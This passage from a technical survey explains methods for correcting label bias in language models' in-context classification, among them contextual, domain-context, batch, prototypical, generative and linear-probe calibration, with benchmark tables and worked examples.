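| LAMA | 62.0 (2.4) | 61.8 (2.9) | 63.8 (1.0) | 63.6 (1.3) |

On AGNews with four demonstrations, accuracy rose by almost 25 points and the spread nearly disappeared. The largest gain was on DBPedia with no demonstrations, where accuracy rose from 22.0% to 59.7%, a bigger increase than the "up to 30.0%" in the paper's abstract. Adding one DBPedia demonstration had made the 2.7-billion-parameter model less accurate, but after calibration it raised accuracy from 38.7% to 61.6%.

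With eight demonstrations, the correction no longer improves results on RTE, SST-2 and LAMA. The small losses are all within one standard deviation, so they aren't evidence of harm. The correction can still help with eight demonstrations, though. TREC gained more with eight than with four, and the 2.7-billion-parameter model went from 54.0% to 82.0% on SST-2 with eight. The large model already scored 95.6% on that dataset, so there was little bias left to remove.

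Each set of demonstrations had only one order, so the spread combines the effects of order and examples, and it doesn't measure flips.

To test the estimated shift, Zhao and colleagues used validation data to find the best possible divisors for AGNews. Contextual calibration performed nearly as well as those divisors without using labels. This is good evidence for the dummy estimate, but AGNews is the dataset on which the method did best in the table.

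They also compared dummy inputs, using AGNews with no demonstrations and SST-2 with one:

| Dummy input | AGNews | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 48.5 | 66.5 |
| "N/A" | 64.5 | 74.2 |
| "[MASK]" | 63.8 | 74.5 |
| Empty string | 64.7 | 72.9 |
| Average of these three | 66.5 | 79.0 |
| "the" | 59.0 | 69.1 |
| "abc" | 57.3 | 77.5 |
| "the man." | 62.0 | 79.4 |
| "dasjhasjkdhjskdhds" | 64.5 | 79.3 |

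Every dummy input did better than no correction, even keyboard gibberish, but the choice of input changed the score by about ten points on each dataset. "abc" did well on one dataset and worst on the other. Averaging over three strings did well on both, but Zhao and colleagues chose that method because it was best on AGNews, so its score there is slightly inflated.

### Random words from the task's own texts

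If these strings were free of content, they should all have produced much the same prior. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, found that "N/A" is not neutral. When they used it to calibrate GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on three sentiment datasets, the model leaned further towards Positive, and longer strings of "N/A" made this worse. Dividing by the prior moves predictions away from whichever label the dummy input favors, so GPT-J was probably treating "N/A" as a mildly negative review. Random English words didn't have this effect.

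They also found a bias that comes from the subject matter of the texts. Medical notes, for example, mostly concern people who are unwell, so a model may associate their ordinary vocabulary with "sick" rather than "healthy", even in a note about a healthy patient. Fei and colleagues call this domain-label bias. They measure it by giving the model random English words and then random words from the task's own texts, in both cases as many as an average text contains:

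domain-label bias = ½ Σ_c | p(c | random English words) − p(c | random task words) |

On a dataset of tweets about immigrants and women, GPT-J gave "neutral" and "hate" about equal probability when the input was random English words. When the input was random words from the tweets, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95, a bias of about 0.45. An input of "N/A" can't reveal this bias because it contains none of the words that cause it.

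Their remedy, domain-context calibration, still uses division but changes the dummy input. It pools the words of the unlabeled texts, randomly draws enough of them to make a text of average length, and records the model's label probabilities for that text. It repeats this 20 times and uses the average as the prior. Random drawing removes word order and mixes words from all classes, so the dummy input has the vocabulary of the task but little meaning.

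Fei and colleagues tested the method with eight demonstrations and five random draws, using 24 datasets for GPT-J and 12 of them for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They report macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes. A model that gives the same answer to every input scores about 33 on a balanced two-class dataset. The table shows selected results.

| Dataset | GPT-J, uncorrected | GPT-J, contextual | GPT-J, domain-context | GPT-3, uncorrected | GPT-3, contextual | GPT-3, domain-context |
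|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets | 32.8 | 36.4 | 61.2 | 36.8 | 49.5 | 59.0 |
| Ironic tweets | 60.0 | 50.3 | 62.4 | 42.7 | 37.5 | 62.7 |
| Offensive tweets | 59.4 | 51.0 | 68.3 | 59.3 | 60.5 | 64.8 |
| AG News | 68.4 | 76.8 | 81.5 | 79.9 | 86.0 | 85.9 |
| SST-2 | 91.0 | 90.8 | 94.0 | 96.0 | 96.4 | 96.3 |
| CB | 24.8 | 27.8 | 42.3 | 53.7 | 49.0 | 51.1 |

Before correction, GPT-J labeled nearly every tweet in the first row as hateful, and contextual calibration hardly changed that. Contextual calibration also lowered GPT-J's score on 12 of the 24 datasets, some only slightly. Domain-context calibration lowered none of them and raised the average from 48.9 to 59.1. With GPT-3, it had no advantage over "N/A" on news topics and film reviews, which fits the explanation, because these tasks have little domain-label bias.

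More demonstrations didn't solve the problem. Uncorrected GPT-3 averaged 51.5 on the three tweet datasets with no demonstrations and 48.0 with sixteen. Fei and colleagues tested an instruction-tuned successor, text-davinci-002, with a description of the task added. It scored 64.1 uncorrected, 56.7 after contextual calibration and 68.1 after domain-context calibration. All of these models are several years old.

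A user could also avoid domain-label bias by choosing label words unrelated to the subject. On the hateful tweets, the labels "X" and "Y" removed the bias and raised the uncorrected score. But "neutral" and "hate" with domain-context calibration gave the best result, presumably because meaningful labels also give the model information about the task.

The method needs unlabeled texts, although 50 were enough in tests on four datasets. It also assumes that an even split between labels is the right starting point. If four in five posts in a collection are hateful, the random words will come mostly from hateful posts, and dividing by the model's prior on those words will remove a preference that was partly correct.

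### Labels of several tokens

Contextual calibration in its original form uses only the first token of each label. It can't tell "very positive" from "very negative", because both begin with "very". The obvious repair is to use the probability of the whole label, which is the product of its token probabilities:

p(c | x) = p(t₁ | x) · p(t₂ | x, t₁) · … · p(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

A label's probability is the product of its token probabilities, each at most one, so longer labels tend to get lower probabilities whatever they mean. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, call this label length bias. Taking the n-th root, where n is the number of tokens, turns the product into a geometric mean and removes the direct penalty for length. However, it favors labels with predictable endings. After "Business &", for instance, a model may give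 "Finance" a probability close to one, which raises the average for the whole label.

Their method, normalized contextual calibration, therefore takes the root first and then divides by the prior from content-free inputs:

score(c | x) = p(c | x)^(1/n) / p₀(c)

where p₀(c) is the average of the same n-th root over the dummy inputs. They illustrate it with an absurd sixth label added to the five sentiment classes: the long opening sentence of *A Tale of Two Cities*. Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters had to classify "This product has completely changed my life for the better!", for which the right label is "very positive". The table shows the three labels that matter, with scores that each method has rescaled to sum to one.

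| Label | Raw product | n-th root only | Division only | Root, then division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very positive | 0.13 | 0.20 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.81 |
| positive | 0.86 | 0.39 | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 0.14 |
| "It was the best of times…" | 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

Division alone makes a label's score depend on its length, because the score is a product of ratios, one per token. Suppose a real input makes every token of every label 1.5 times as likely as the dummy input does. A one-token label then scores 1.5, but a ten-token label scores 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Taking the n-th root, where n is the number of tokens in the label, gives both a score of 1.5.

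The same thing happens on real tasks. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense tested eight datasets, using five demonstrations and five random draws. On DBPedia, Llama 3.1 scored a macro-F1 of 83.4 without correction, 1.0 with division alone, and 92.5 with the root and division together. On Banking77, which has 77 types of customer request, the corresponding scores were 37.8, 0.1 and 59.5. Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5, GPT-J and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 showed the same pattern on both datasets.

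Those near-zero scores also show why a small spread can mislead. Across random sets of demonstrations, division alone had a lower standard deviation than no correction (0.034 against 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1) because many of its scores were near zero.

The full method lowered Llama 3.1's score from 83.8 to 78.0 on AG News and from 42.3 to 38.2 on SST-5. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense attribute this to the small number of classes, because five demonstrations can include all four or five labels and make the correction unnecessary. The dummy strings may also have contributed. When the researchers replaced these strings with random words from the task, as in domain-context calibration, but kept the n-th root, the scores were 83.8 on AG News and 44.2 on SST-5, no worse than without correction.

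### When two dummies match

Some tasks ask about the relation between two texts. In QNLI, for example, the model sees a question and a sentence and has to say whether the sentence answers the question. A content-free version has to fill both places:

```
Question: N/A
Sentence: N/A
Label:
```

The two "N/A"s mean little on their own, but they are identical, and the task is to judge how two texts relate. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) suggest that the model takes the match as a sign of entailment (one text supporting the other) and so leans towards "yes". They tested two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model with one demonstration per class, using five different sets of demonstrations. The table gives mean accuracy on five sentence-pair tasks, with standard deviations in parentheses. MNLI and RTE are entailment tasks like CB, and QQP involves judging whether two questions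 mean the same thing.

| Dataset | PaLM 2-S, uncorrected | PaLM 2-S, contextual | PaLM 2-L, uncorrected | PaLM 2-L, contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 81.2 (1.9) | 56.9 (3.3) | 64.7 (3.5) | 69.7 (4.9) |
| CB | 45.7 (10.6) | 29.6 (7.9) | 92.9 (2.2) | 85.7 (7.8) |
| MNLI | 68.5 (8.0) | 60.1 (11.3) | 72.8 (3.7) | 79.5 (3.5) |
| RTE | 80.9 (1.3) | 79.8 (0.9) | 75.1 (2.1) | 80.0 (2.5) |
| QQP | 63.9 (0.7) | 65.6 (5.3) | 82.6 (0.8) | 81.2 (2.0) |

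Contextual calibration lowered the smaller model's accuracy on QNLI from 81.2% to 56.9%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. With 5,463 test pairs and small standard deviations, this drop is unlikely to be noise. The drop on CB, from 45.7% to 29.6%, is weaker evidence because CB has only 56 test pairs, so 16 points amount to nine pairs.

Calibration fails only in some cases. The larger model gained five points on QNLI, and GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters had improved on CB at every number of demonstrations. In Zhao and colleagues' results for GPT-2 on CB, calibration without demonstrations cut accuracy from 44.6% to 17.9%, worse than picking one of the three labels at random, but with eight demonstrations it raised accuracy from 48.9% to 63.2%. Whether the content-free input works therefore depends on the task, the model and the rest of the prompt.

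Random words don't reliably fix the problem either. Domain-context calibration raised PaLM 2-S's accuracy to 65.7% on CB but lowered it to 65.6% on QNLI. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the model finds accidental connections in the scrambled text. They propose estimating the prior from real inputs instead.

The accuracy losses are measured, but the explanation for them is a hypothesis, and it conflicts with one reported result. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 90% for the pair of "N/A"s, about 80% for real matching pairs and about 30% for non-matching pairs. Without correction, every answer is right. After correction, a matching pair scores 0.80/0.90, or 0.89, for "yes" and 0.20/0.10, or 2.0, for "no". Every pair now gets "no", and accuracy on a balanced dataset drops to 50%. A dummy that looks like entailment should therefore push predictions away from entailment, yet Zhou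 and colleagues describe the corrected QNLI predictions as biased towards it. Either that description refers to the dummy's own bias, or the dummy in that prompt was biased towards "no" and something besides matching strings caused the loss.

A user can spot this kind of failure without knowing its cause. The earliest sign is a prior above or below nearly all the scores of real inputs. A useful threshold has to fall among those scores, so using such a prior as the threshold gives almost every input the same label. In the invented example, the dummy gets 90% for "yes" and no real pair gets more than about 80%.

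The predicted label distribution after the correction shows the same thing. Calibration should make lopsided predictions more even. If predictions were roughly even before and almost all "no" afterwards, the correction has added a bias, unless the data really is that unbalanced. The spread across demonstration sets doesn't reveal this problem. On QNLI, the smaller model's spread was only 3.3 points after correction because it performed consistently badly.

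Another quick test is to change the dummy input. The user can put "N/A" in one place and "[MASK]" in the other, or use random words in both. If the prior changes a lot, it reflects the dummy at least as much as the prompt. Two unrelated real sentences are not a neutral substitute, because the correct answer for them is "no". A hundred labeled pairs, if available, are enough to reveal a loss as large as the 24 points on QNLI.

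## Estimating the bias from real inputs

Batch calibration, which Zhou and colleagues proposed after content-free inputs had failed on sentence pairs, takes the threshold from the scores of real inputs. If the classes are equally common and the model has no label bias, its average label probabilities over many inputs should be about even. The method treats any departure from that as bias:

1. Run the prompt on M unlabeled inputs and record the log-probability of each label.
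2. Average the results for each label c: b(c) = (1/M) Σᵢ log p(c | xᵢ).
3. For every input x, predict the label with the largest value of log p(c | x) − b(c).

With two labels, this subtracts the average log-odds, which is how Guo and Yuan rebalanced their collapsed predictions. Zhou and colleagues also describe the method as dividing each probability by its average, but the two versions can give different labels. Suppose a model gives three reviews probabilities of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95 of being Positive. The average probability is 0.78, so dividing by it labels the middle review Positive. The average log-odds is 1.58, which corresponds to a probability of 0.83, so subtracting it labels the same review Negative.

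Batch calibration needs no extra model calls if the batch consists of the inputs the user wants to classify anyway. The user does have to wait for the whole batch before labeling anything. To avoid the wait, Zhou and colleagues offer a running estimate, which updates the correction after each mini-batch:

bₙ₊₁ = (n · bₙ + mean of the new mini-batch) / (n + 1)

Early inputs then get a rougher correction than late ones, and the same text could get a different label depending on when it arrives.

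A user with some labeled data can also scale the correction by a factor γ, subtracting γ · b(c) instead of b(c). Setting γ to 0 gives no correction, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary batch calibration. Zhou and colleagues searched for the best value between −5 and 5, using 128 labeled examples per class. Mean accuracy over 13 tasks rose from 74.3% to 75.3%. The largest gains were on CB (75.0% to 83.9%) and on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset (68.6% to 74.3%), while accuracy fell by between one and two points on four other datasets.

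### Clusters instead of an average

Han, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models*, had earlier used unlabeled inputs in a different way. They look for one cluster of scores per class and put the boundary between the clusters. For each input, x is the list of its log label probabilities, and the method describes how these lists are spread as a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions:

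P(x) = Σₙ αₙ · G(x | μₙ, Cₙ)

Here μₙ is the center of cluster n, Cₙ describes its width and direction, and αₙ is its share of the inputs. The expectation-maximization algorithm fits these values by alternately estimating which cluster each input belongs to and refitting the clusters.

The clusters are unlabeled, so the method matches each to a different label, choosing the matching with the highest total log-probability for the assigned labels at the cluster centers. Suppose the probability of Positive is 0.90 at the center of one cluster and 0.70 at the center of the other. The model would label both Positive. Matching the first to Positive and the second to Negative gives ln 0.90 + ln 0.30, or −1.31, while the reverse gives −2.66, so the method labels the second cluster Negative.

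The result depends on where the fitting starts, so Han and colleagues repeat it 100 times and keep the fit with the highest matching total. On the 14 classes of DBPedia, with GPT-J and eight demonstrations, this rule gave 95.1% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the usual choice of keeping the fit with the highest likelihood. To classify an input, the method picks the cluster with the highest density G at that point and ignores the shares αₙ.

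The fitting adds no model calls if it uses the inputs to be classified, but a separate unlabeled set requires one call per text. The method assumes that the scores of each class form a distinct, roughly Gaussian cluster, so it fails when the scores don't separate the classes. On RTE, for example, it didn't help the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2.

Across nine datasets and five models with 0.8 to 176 billion parameters, prototypical calibration raised accuracy by an average of 13 points over no correction and 6 points over contextual calibration. With four film-review demonstrations, the same GPT-2 model averaged 66.3% uncorrected, 79.9% after contextual calibration and 90.4% after prototypical calibration. The standard deviation across prompts fell from 13.7 points to 0.6. The gains were smaller for the largest model, BLOOM, which with eight demonstrations averaged 75.8% uncorrected, 78.4% after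 contextual calibration and 80.2% after prototypical calibration.

### Five methods on thirteen tasks

Zhou and colleagues compared these methods on 13 tasks, most of which involve two or more texts. The table shows average accuracy in percent. The first two rows are means over five sets of demonstrations, and the last two come from single runs.

| Model and prompt | Uncorrected | Contextual | Domain-context | Prototypical | Batch |
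|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S, one demonstration per class | 66.2 | 62.4 | 65.0 | 67.7 | 74.4 |
| PaLM 2-L, one demonstration per class | 75.2 | 77.8 | 76.9 | 76.1 | 81.1 |
| PaLM 2-M, one demonstration per class | 67.6 | 71.2 | 67.6 | 64.7 | 72.5 |
| PaLM 2-S, no demonstrations | 63.0 | 59.4 | 58.9 | 52.2 | 64.1 |

Batch calibration has the best average in every row, beating the next-best method by almost seven points in the first row and by about one point in the last two. Without demonstrations, it lowered accuracy on CB from 85.7% to 67.9%, though that is a difference of only ten sentence pairs.

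On QNLI, where contextual calibration had failed with PaLM 2-S, batch calibration scored 82.5%, slightly above the uncorrected 81.2%. It raised PaLM 2-L from 64.7% to 87.9% on the same task. Prototypical calibration was unstable. With PaLM 2-L on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no reading questions, it averaged 64.4% with a standard deviation of 22.4 points, while the uncorrected model scored 90.0%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the instability to the method's flexible, curved boundary, which can overfit.

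Batch calibration also made the choice of label words matter less. With ten pairs of label words for RTE, some of them emoji, PaLM 2-S scored between 65.3% and 81.2% before calibration. After batch calibration, it scored at least 78% with nine pairs and 70.0% with the other.

The developers of batch calibration produced these results and reran the competing methods themselves. They computed each average over the entire test set, which ranged from 56 inputs for CB to 40,430 for QQP. In a separate test of batch size, they found that about 10 unlabeled inputs were enough for strong performance, while prototypical calibration needed more than 500 to stabilize. But Han and colleagues, who developed prototypical calibration, had reported that a handful of texts was enough to beat contextual calibration on three two-class datasets.

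Ten inputs may be too few to estimate the bias reliably, even when the two classes are equally common overall. A random sample of ten will contain seven or more of one class about a third of the time, and the average prediction will then reflect that imbalance as well as the model's bias.

### When the batch is unbalanced

If the classes really are unequal, a larger batch doesn't help. Consider ten reviews, nine of them negative, and a model that classifies all of them correctly:

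| Number of reviews | P(Positive) | True label | Uncorrected | After batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| 4 | 0.30 | Negative | Negative | Positive |
| 1 | 0.90 | Positive | Positive | Positive |

The average probability of Positive is 0.235. For the four reviews at 0.30, dividing by the average probabilities gives 0.30/0.235, or 1.28, for Positive and 0.70/0.765, or 0.92, for Negative. All four flip from Negative to Positive, and accuracy falls from 100% to 60%. Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities puts the threshold at 0.17 rather than 0.235, but the same four reviews flip.

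If the four reviews scored 0.30 are instead positive, the classes are equal in size, the uncorrected model is right on 60% of the reviews, and batch calibration raises accuracy to 100%. The scores are the same in both cases, so without labels or outside knowledge of the class shares, a user can't tell whether a low average comes from a biased model or a mostly negative batch.

Benchmarks can hide this problem because many have classes of nearly equal size. In MRPC, however, about two thirds of the pairs are paraphrases, and batch calibration lowered PaLM 2-L's accuracy on it from 73.2% to 70.4%. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (Tan, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested two Qwen2.5 models on MRPC with one to five demonstrations, and batch calibration lowered accuracy in all ten combinations, by up to 3.6 points.

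This evidence is indirect because MRPC differs from the other datasets in more than its class shares. PaLM 2-M gained almost nine points on MRPC despite its imbalanced classes, perhaps because the model's label bias was larger than the imbalance.

Han and colleagues tested how class imbalance in the unlabeled set affects prototypical calibration. They built nine unlabeled sets with different shares of positive examples for SST-2 and for Subj, which separates subjective from objective sentences. Balanced sets gave the highest accuracy, but prototypical calibration still beat contextual calibration on both datasets when the set came almost entirely from one class. They attribute this to ignoring the cluster shares αₙ, which keeps a small cluster from losing inputs just because it is small.

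An idealized example shows why clusters cope better than an average. Suppose negative inputs have log-odds centered on −3 and positive inputs on 1, each with a standard deviation of 1, and suppose that the clustering finds these centers exactly. This table compares the threshold and accuracy of four rules when the classes are equal and when 90% of inputs are negative:

| Rule | Threshold, equal classes | Accuracy | Threshold, 90% negative | Accuracy |
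|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0 | 92.0% | 0 | 98.3% |
| Batch average | −1 | 97.7% | −2.6 | 69.0% |
| Clusters, shares ignored | −1 | 97.7% | −1 | 97.7% |
| Clusters, shares used | −1 | 97.7% | −0.45 | 98.8% |

The average shifts with the mix of inputs, but the cluster centers do not. Ignoring the clusters' shares is the right choice when the unlabeled set is lopsided and the inputs to classify are balanced, the mismatch Han and colleagues had in mind. When the inputs to classify are lopsided too, using the shares is slightly better, and the uncorrected model does almost as well because its bias happens to favor the common class.

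Real clusters can be harder to find. Han and colleagues use k-means, a simpler clustering method, as a starting point. In the ten-review example, k-means would group the four reviews at 0.30 with the one at 0.90, which reproduces the batch average's mistake.

### Inputs written by the model

Generative calibration avoids the user's batch altogether. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning*, give the model its usual demonstrations followed by the word "Review:" and let it write a new review. They then add "Sentiment:" and record the label probabilities. After L repetitions, the average is the label prior:

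p₀(c) = (1/L) Σ p(c | generated input)

The method uses 100 repetitions, so each new prompt requires 100 short generations plus the label readings. It needs no unlabeled data. Because the model generates the reviews, the true class shares in the user's data don't affect the prior.

Jiang and colleagues also state the assumption behind the correction more precisely than earlier work. They call it label shift: the model has a good idea of what positive and negative reviews look like but a wrong idea of how common each is. If so, the right correction is:

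corrected p(c | x) ∝ p(c | x) · q(c) / p₀(c)

where q(c) is the true share of class c. Contextual calibration has the same form if q(c) is equal for all classes, so it drops out.

One test of the assumption gave GPT-2, GPT-Neo and GPT-J four film-review demonstrations in all sixteen label patterns. It measured AUROC, the probability that a random positive review gets a higher score than a random negative one, which a constant shift can't change. For the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, AUROC was typically above 0.95, while the average F1 score barely reached 0.8. The ranking was therefore good for nearly every pattern, and the threshold was the main problem. This is stronger evidence for the assumption than a rise in accuracy after correction, but film reviews are an easy task, and a good ranking doesn't prove that a constant shift would make the probabilities accurate.

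Across 12 datasets and 12 models, generative calibration improved macro-F1 by up to 27 points over the uncorrected model and by up to 9 points over earlier calibration methods. Those are the largest gains, so typical gains should be smaller.

The formula also suggests a remedy for imbalance when the user knows the class shares. In the ten-review example, the true shares are 0.10 Positive and 0.90 Negative. With the batch average in place of p₀, a review with a Positive probability of 0.30 scores 0.30 × 0.10/0.235, or 0.13, for Positive and 0.70 × 0.90/0.765, or 0.82, for Negative. The threshold for Positive rises to 0.73, which again classifies all ten reviews correctly. The correction now removes only the gap between the model's average of 0.235 and the true share of 0.10.

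The class shares are harder to estimate. Jiang and colleagues tried two established ways to estimate them without labels, but the estimates were so unstable that the corrected model performed well below the uncorrected one, so they went back to assuming that the classes were equally common. A small labeled sample is a safer source. With 100 randomly chosen inputs and a true share of 10%, the standard error is 3 percentage points.

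### Moving the answers around

In multiple-choice questions, the user can move the answers so that each letter is correct equally often. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) do this in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* to measure how much a model favors each letter from A to D. On 1,000 MMLU questions balanced this way, Llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%. Moving every right answer to A raised its accuracy on the benchmark from 53.1% to 68.2%, while moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%.

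Part of the bias comes from the option letters. For GPT-3.5, removing the letters and asking for the text of the answer reduced the spread in accuracy between positions from 5.5 points to 1.0. Shuffling the letters barely reduced it. But removing the letters usually lowered accuracy in other models, so Zheng and colleagues don't recommend it as a fix.

Their method, PriDe, assumes that the probability of a letter is the product of two independent parts, rescaled to sum to one:

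P(letter i) ∝ prior(i) × belief(option placed at i)

The prior covers both the letter and its position. The belief concerns only the content of the option and doesn't change with the order. Rotating n options through n orders pairs every letter with every option once. If the user averages the log-probability of each letter over the rotations, the beliefs add the same amount to every letter, so the differences between the averages come from the prior:

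prior(i) ∝ exp( average over rotations of log P(letter i) )

Suppose a question has two options, the model's belief in the right one is 0.60, and its prior for A is 0.70. With the right option at A, the model gives A a probability of 0.78. With the right option at B, it gives A 0.61, so it answers A both times. The log-odds of A are 1.25 and 0.44, and their average is 0.85, which corresponds to the prior of 0.70. Subtracting 0.85 from each leaves 0.41 and −0.41, so the corrected answer is right in both orders.

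Averaging the answers over all rotations also removes such a bias, but it takes n calls for each question with n options. PriDe rotates the options for only about 5% of the questions and applies the prior it estimates from them to the rest. With four options, this adds 15% to the number of calls, compared with 300% for rotating every question. PriDe needs no labels, and the correct answers can be unevenly distributed across the letters because the rotation puts each option at each letter.

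PriDe's weak point is its assumption that one prior fits all questions. Zheng and colleagues found that a model's preferences were moderately similar across subjects, which supports the assumption. But demonstrations can change those preferences. Llama-30B chose C too rarely without demonstrations and too often with five. A user who changes the prompt therefore has to estimate the prior again. PriDe corrects for option order, which is a separate problem from demonstration order. Labels such as "Positive" and "Negative" can't be rotated in this way because their meaning is fixed.

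### Demonstrations that change with every query

Many systems choose new demonstrations for each query, usually by finding similar labeled examples. Each query then has its own prompt and its own label prior. Contextual calibration with three dummy inputs would take four model runs per query instead of one, and running a separate batch of inputs for every prompt would take even more.

Tan and colleagues use the demonstrations to estimate the bias. A left-to-right model produces label probabilities before it reads each label, including the labels in the demonstrations. Surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual label. If the model gives Positive a 20% probability and the demonstration's label is Positive, the surprise is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61.

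They tested the idea by adding demonstrations to fixed prompts on four two-class datasets. The more surprising the label, the further the model's prior shifted towards it. The prior also shifted away from the most recent label, the reverse of GPT-3's recency bias, but this effect faded as they added more demonstrations.

Surprise calibration records a value for each class c at each demonstration. For the actual label the value is −log p(c), and for every other class it is log p(c). In the example above, the values are 1.61 for Positive and ln 0.80, or −0.22, for Negative. A small recurrent network, which processes the values in order, turns them into an adjustment a(c) for the query:

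corrected log p(c | x) = log p(c | x) + a(c)

The corrected probabilities must then be rescaled to sum to one. The method uses only one call per query, but training the network requires labeled queries and one call for each. The method also assumes that the pattern of surprises predicts the bias in the same way for new prompts.

The table shows average accuracy in percent over eight datasets, with three demonstrations chosen by word overlap:

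| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 74.1 | 77.4 |
| Contextual, separate prior for each query | 72.8 | 78.2 |
| Batch, one average for all queries | 76.5 | 78.8 |
| Batch, separate average for each query | 76.0 | 78.8 |
| Surprise | 78.7 | 81.0 |

Surprise calibration has the best average, but it is the only method in the table that learns from labels. Linear probe calibration, a simpler method that also uses labels, averaged 76.8% and 79.6%, between one and two points lower. For the smaller model, a single batch average for all the changing prompts produced about half of the gain, which suggests that much of the bias is common to all the prompts.

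Surprise calibration matched or improved on the uncorrected model in every test with three demonstrations, but with one demonstration it lowered the smaller model's accuracy on film reviews from 78.5% to 76.6%.

### Extreme predictions in fault diagnosis

Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026), in *TriCalRAG*, tested contextual and batch calibration on the practical task of deciding whether five lines from a computer system's log show a fault. They used four datasets, each with 75 faulty and 75 normal incidents, and two models, Qwen2.5-14B and the 22-billion-parameter Mistral-Small. The prompts contained no demonstrations, two fixed ones, or three retrieved for their similarity to the incident.

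Some of the combinations gave almost the same answer every time. Without demonstrations, Mistral-Small reported a fault for every incident in one dataset. Patel and colleagues call a combination degenerate if it reports a fault in fewer than 15% or more than 85% of cases. The table counts the degenerate combinations out of eight for each type of prompt:

| Prompt | Uncorrected | Contextual | Batch |
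|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Two fixed demonstrations | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Three retrieved demonstrations | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total out of 24 | 11 | 10 | 12 |

Neither correction helped much overall, and contextual calibration made two of the retrieval prompts degenerate. Unequal classes can't explain why batch calibration failed here, because exactly half of the incidents were faulty.

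The result is still surprising, since subtracting an average usually splits the scores fairly evenly. A skewed distribution is one possible explanation. If 90 incidents have log-odds of 5 and ten have −3, the average is 4.2. Subtracting it changes none of the predictions, so 90% of the incidents still get the same answer. Subtracting the median instead might balance the predictions, but that alone wouldn't make them accurate, because a split among 90 nearly identical scores would be close to arbitrary.

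Patel and colleagues computed these counts from next-token probabilities, but their main results come from complete written answers, so the two sets of results aren't interchangeable. In the written answers, retrieval also kept seven of eight combinations out of the extreme range, compared with two of eight without demonstrations. Patel and colleagues argue that retrieved examples add information about each incident that a fixed correction can't supply. Some of the benefit may come from near-duplicates, since the search excluded the incident itself but not others that closely resembled it.

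## Fitting the correction on labelled examples

Dividing by a label prior adds the same constant to every input's log-odds, which can't help if the model ranks the inputs in the wrong order. With labeled examples, a user can fit a scale as well. For two classes, the corrected log-odds are:

a · m + b

Here m is the model's log-odds for an input, a is the slope and b is the offset. A label prior supplies only b and leaves a at 1.

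A negative slope reverses the model's ranking. Suppose a user codes negative reviews as "1" and positive reviews as "0", but the model treats 1 as the better rating. In this invented example, m is the log-odds of "1":

| Review | Correct label | m | −m + 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scathing | 1 | −1.5 | 2.25 |
| Disappointed | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Fairly pleased | 0 | 1.0 | −0.25 |
| Glowing | 0 | 2.5 | −1.75 |

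Without correction, the model labels only the disappointed review correctly. An offset alone can reach at most 50% accuracy, by giving all four reviews the same label. A slope of −1 with an offset of 0.75 labels all four correctly. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (Gundem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which accuracy is 30% uncorrected, 50% with the best offset, and 80% with a slope and an offset.

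With two classes, only the sign of the slope a matters for predictions. If a is positive, the threshold is at m = −b/a. An offset alone could put it there too, so the size of a affects only the model's confidence. With more classes, the sizes of the slopes also affect predictions. Each class c except a reference class gets its own score, a_c · m_c + b_c, where m_c is its log-odds against the reference class. The boundary between classes 1 and 2 is the line a₁m₁ + b₁ = a₂m₂ + b₂. Changing the offsets moves this line, and changing the ratio of the slopes tilts it.

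### Learning the slope

Linear probe calibration, which Tan and colleagues compared with surprise calibration, learns the correction from labeled examples outside the prompt. Abbas, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing In-context Learning via Linear Probe Calibration*, describe it as follows:

1. Keep the demonstrations fixed and run the prompt on each extra labeled input.
2. Record the list p of label probabilities.
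3. Use gradient descent to find a matrix A and a vector b for which softmax(Ap + b) gives the correct labels high probabilities.
4. Apply the same A and b to new inputs.

With C classes, the method fits C² + C numbers, which is 6 for two classes and 210 for the 14 classes of DBPedia. With two classes, the probabilities sum to one, so the six numbers only determine a threshold and which side of it counts as Positive.

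The table gives accuracy in percent with four demonstrations. The averages cover seven datasets, and the TREC columns include the standard deviation over five sets of demonstrations.

| Model | Average, uncorrected | Average, contextual | Average, linear probe | TREC, uncorrected | TREC, contextual | TREC, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5B | 48.1 | 58.3 | 63.1 | 24.0 (6.3) | 41.3 (4.7) | 46.0 (3.2) |
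| GPT-J, 6B | 62.8 | 67.7 | 72.2 | 37.7 (4.2) | 46.0 (5.1) | 65.3 (1.5) |
| Llama-2, 13B | 74.5 | 77.2 | 80.5 | 62.5 (14.7) | 75.3 (7.2) | 75.7 (2.1) |

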